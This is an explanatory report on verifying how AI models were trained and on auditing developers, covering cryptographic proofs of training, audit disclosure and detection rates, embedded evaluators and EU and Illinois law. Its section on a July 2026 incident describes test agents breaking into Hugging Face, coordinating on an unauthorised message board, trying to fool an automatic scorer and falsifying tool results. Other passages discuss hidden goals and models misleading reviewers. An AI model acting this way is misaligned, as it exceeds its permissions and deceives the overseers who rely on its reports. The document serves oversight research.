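Proofs of training began with what Jia and colleagues called proof-of-learning. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer saves the weights and the state of the optimizer at many points during training, along with a list of the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between saved points, repeats the training and compares the results. The developer keeps the records from the public but must show them to the verifier.

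A verifier who repeats a random 1% of the training steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. A single false step can replace the whole model, so the verifier should also repeat the steps where the weights changed most.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks. The developer commits to the random seed before training, which leaves less room to invent a convincing history afterwards. The verifier also checks whether each saved version of the model makes smaller errors on the batches logged just before it than on similar data, because a network does unusually well for a while on data it has just seen. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that this can confirm the use of the listed data but can't rule out that the developer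 secretly added more.

Liu and Sharma's own system records a hash of the data and a compressed summary of the weights at every update, links the records in a chain, and repeats randomly chosen updates. With the system running, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machine, which is a strong assumption because the developer is the party being checked. The checks also require the verifier to hold at least the final weights, so someone who can only query the model would have to rely on another party.

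Full cryptographic proofs of training avoid that assumption but are far slower. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes up to a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the network's size, proving a million updates of a network with 100 billion weights could take one machine about 300 years.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models with up to 13 billion weights by proving only the value of a training objective for the committed weights on a 512-token sample. For the largest model, committing to the weights took roughly half an hour, and the proof then took 130.6 seconds. The proof shows how well the finished network fits some text, but not how it was trained. This is a serious gap for a Scientist AI, because safe and dangerous Predictors can have the same loss.

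### A chain for a Scientist AI

Ideally, an outsider who receives a forecast of 0.05 for rain in Montreal could trace it back to the training data. The table lists the links she would need, where D is the contextualized dataset and θ is the finished weights.

| Link | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer committed to the original sources and to D before training | Shown at scale |
| The published sorting code turned the sources into D | Not shown |
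| The published training code ran on D, from random weights, and produced θ | Shown only on small models |
| θ produced the answer to this query | Shown at scale, for a whole-number version of a language model |
| The published scaffold, with threshold α, released the answer | Shown only on small models, for comparable code in secure hardware |

The proof of training has to end with the same commitment to θ that the proof of the answer uses. Otherwise, the outsider has two valid proofs about two different models.

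Nobody has proved the sorting step, partly because LawZero has not published a finished algorithm for contextualization. If a language model of Maverick's size rewrote 10 trillion tokens, proving all of its work at FlashProve's speed would take one H100 about 2,900 years. Proving the work on a random 1 in 10,000 records would take about three and a half months, which is practical, but it would miss most small sets of badly sorted records.

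The training link is harder to supply. For a full-sized Predictor, someone would have to inspect the training records and repeat parts of the run under confidentiality, and the public would have to trust that person's report. The developer could still cryptographically commit to the data, code and saved weights now, so that others could check them later with a better method.

### Facts that a valid chain leaves open

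According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a valid proof certifies only the relation encoded in it, given the proof system's security assumptions. A proof that a model produced a given answer therefore does not verify how the model was trained. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) explicitly excludes training verification and poisoned data from what such proofs cover.

A proof of training also has limits, starting with the dataset. A developer could leave out every report of an accident at one firm's reactors, and the remaining records would still be genuine, the commitment would match and every proof would be valid. Outsiders can detect some omissions if they know what to look for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights and later proves the answers to auditors' questions about both. An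 auditor could take a regulator's public list of accidents and ask how many of the reports are in D. She couldn't ask whether D is neutral, because nobody can write a program that tests for neutrality.

These proofs also can't reveal discarded runs. If a developer trained 50 Predictors and released the one that suited it best, it could give a valid proof for that run without disclosing the other 49. Drawing the seed from a public lottery after the developer commits to the data and code would stop the developer from trying thousands of seeds under one commitment. But it could still make 50 commitments to slightly different datasets, so outsiders would need to check a register of runs against the developer's computing bills.

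A proof also cannot show that the published procedure produces a Predictor without goals. If the theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous Predictor, a perfect proof that the developer followed the procedure does not change that figure or support the premises behind it. If the training code contained a mistake, the proof would confirm that the mistaken code ran. If the Predictor had learned to understate the risks of reactors, every understated answer could still come with a valid proof.

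## Who is given access, and what their reports can establish

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from a particular set of weights, but somebody still has to examine those weights and judge the Predictor. Most outsiders will never see the weights and will have to decide how far to trust an auditor's report. Nobody has yet published such a report on a Scientist AI. The closest examples are from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic let small groups of outside researchers study their models.

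### What auditors need to disclose

The statement "We found no hidden goals" means little unless readers know what access the auditors had, which tests they ran, and how often those tests detect deliberately planted faults. Readers also need to know what the developer withheld, who paid for the audit, and who could change or block the report.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. It omits payment and the developer's control over the text.

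Auditors should identify the exact version they tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. A developer could likewise change a Scientist AI's guardrail after an audit, so the audit report should include fingerprints of the weights and the scaffold.

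Without a detection rate, readers can't tell a strong audit from a weak one, whose clean result should barely change their minds. A developer that chooses its own auditor may well prefer a weak one, if only because weak audits cause fewer delays.

The power to block publication weakens even a strong audit. Suppose a developer commissions five independent audits that each detect 80% of hidden goals, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A Predictor with a hidden goal would receive at least one clean report with probability

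1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%,

so, with the same 10% starting probability and 10% false alarm rate as before, the published report would leave a probability of about 7% instead of 2.4%. Redaction can have a similar effect. If the developer could turn half of all alarms into apparently clean reports, a single clean report would leave about 6.6%.

Announcing every audit before it starts would largely solve the first problem, because readers could count the missing reports. If a developer blocked every report that raised an alarm and published every clean one, a missing report would mean the same as an alarm and raise the probability of a hidden goal to 47%.

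*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but the assessors should state when they found the flaw and what the developer changed before publication.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels to show how rigorous an audit was. The levels range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. The paper also discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. The levels would make reports easier to compare, but even a report with a high level would still need a measured detection rate.

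The level of audit a reader needs depends on the claim. She can check a public forecasting record herself, so a light audit may be enough for calibration. But only the developer may know whether it chose between finished Predictors based on their results in deployment. To rely on a claim that it didn't, she needs an audit that would work even if the developer lied.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

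In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

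They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they cooperated, and whether the hacking test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident.

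The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned twice and spent six days there in all. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

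The return visits considerably improved the evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts chosen for signs of the break-in, which could easily make the agents look more focused on the attack than they were. It later used a simple search for agents that had used the message board to add 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

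Auditors of a Scientist AI could use the same method, drawing random queries from the server's log and checking whether the developer's supposedly complete file of harm estimates included them. This would expose a selective file, but it would not detect a query that the developer had removed from both the log and the file.

The records supported a detailed account of the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors of any system should therefore find out whether it could have altered its own logs.

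The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For a Scientist AI, these would be the central questions. A similar investigation might establish that the guardrail released a dangerous answer because the Predictor had underestimated the risk, but not whether this was an isolated mistake or one of many coordinated errors.

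The investigators also had to rely heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Auditors of a Scientist AI should not use the Predictor, or a closely related model, to review the Predictor's records, because the reviewer might have the same bias.

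The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that they note every redaction important to their conclusions, so readers can see where the gaps are. One gap was about how the main model had been trained and used. A similar gap in a report on a Scientist AI would be serious, because the argument that the AI is safe depends on the details of its training.

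### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic began with two outside groups, METR and the consulting firm Accenture. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported in October that METR would have a team of six. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, objected that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint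 business group, and a group of evaluators had warned against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, and METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore couldn't check all the reasons for those conclusions.

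OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The table gives each assessor's subject and one limit on its work.

| Assessor | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI approves the staff it can interview |
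| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Interpretability during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics replied that this was far from employee-level access. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety group, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the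 assessors investigate (the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

One of Apollo's terms of access to OpenAI would be useful elsewhere. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

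Interviewing staff would be particularly valuable when auditing a Scientist AI's developer, because managers can choose between finished Predictors without leaving any trace in the training code. But staff have to feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell auditors less, and readers of the audit report won't know what the auditors missed.

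### What the law could demand

These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can end them. The European Union has stronger powers under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a query interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer doesn't choose these experts, unlike the assessors it invites in.

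The Act covers models placed on the EU market whether or not anyone pays for them, so a non-profit isn't exempt. A Predictor used only for LawZero's own research would generally fall outside these rules. It is unclear whether a released Predictor would count as a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ability to generate text, speech, images or video is an important sign, but the Predictor returns only a number. The Explainer proposes statements in words, so the answer might depend on whether regulators consider the two components together.

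Illinois has the first US law requiring independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. LawZero would currently fall well below the $500 million threshold, even if its known donations and the whole C$300 million from Canada and Germany counted as revenue in a single year.

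The Illinois audits would also provide only indirect evidence about a Scientist AI. The developer hires an auditor to check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a published safety framework. Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended. If a developer promised a maximum calibration error in its framework, an auditor might check that promise, but the law doesn't require the developer to make one.

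Neither law requires evidence that a model is calibrated, honest in LawZero's sense or free of goals, though a European investigation into loss of human control could examine a model's goals. Amodei's June 2026 proposal has a similar emphasis. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory outside tests of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block unsafe models. A developer could pass all these tests with a badly calibrated Predictor.

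### Many researchers or a few auditors

Leaving aside the danger of misuse, releasing the weights to many researchers would probably produce more evidence about the Predictor's behaviour than giving them to a few auditors. Suppose 100 groups each had a 5% chance of finding a hidden goal. If their searches were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%,

compared with 80% for the strong audit described above. But if the groups copied one another's methods and made the equivalent of only ten independent searches, the chance would fall to about 40%. The benefit depends on how different the searches are.

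Giving more groups access would also produce more false alarms. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless Predictor, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. But other groups could repeat the experiment and reject a result that didn't hold up. When only one auditor has the weights, readers can't check its alarms or its clean results this way.

A few auditors with employee-level access could collect evidence that isn't in the weights. They could look for discarded training runs, inspect the live server's logs and ask staff why they chose one Predictor over another. They may also have more computing power, since few university groups could spend $400,000 on a six-day investigation. Publishing the training data and code would let many researchers check more of the training, but it would not reveal records that the developer left out or conversations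 between managers.

Wider access is more valuable for testing calibration and honesty, even if researchers can only query the Predictor without its scaffold. A few auditors with full access to records and staff would produce better evidence for claims about training and selection. A developer that kept its main Predictor closed could release small ones trained with the same code, so that many groups could study what the method tends to produce. Vetted auditors could then check whether the developer had used that code for the large Predictor. Even so, the small Predictors might not reveal a hidden goal that appears only at the larger scale.
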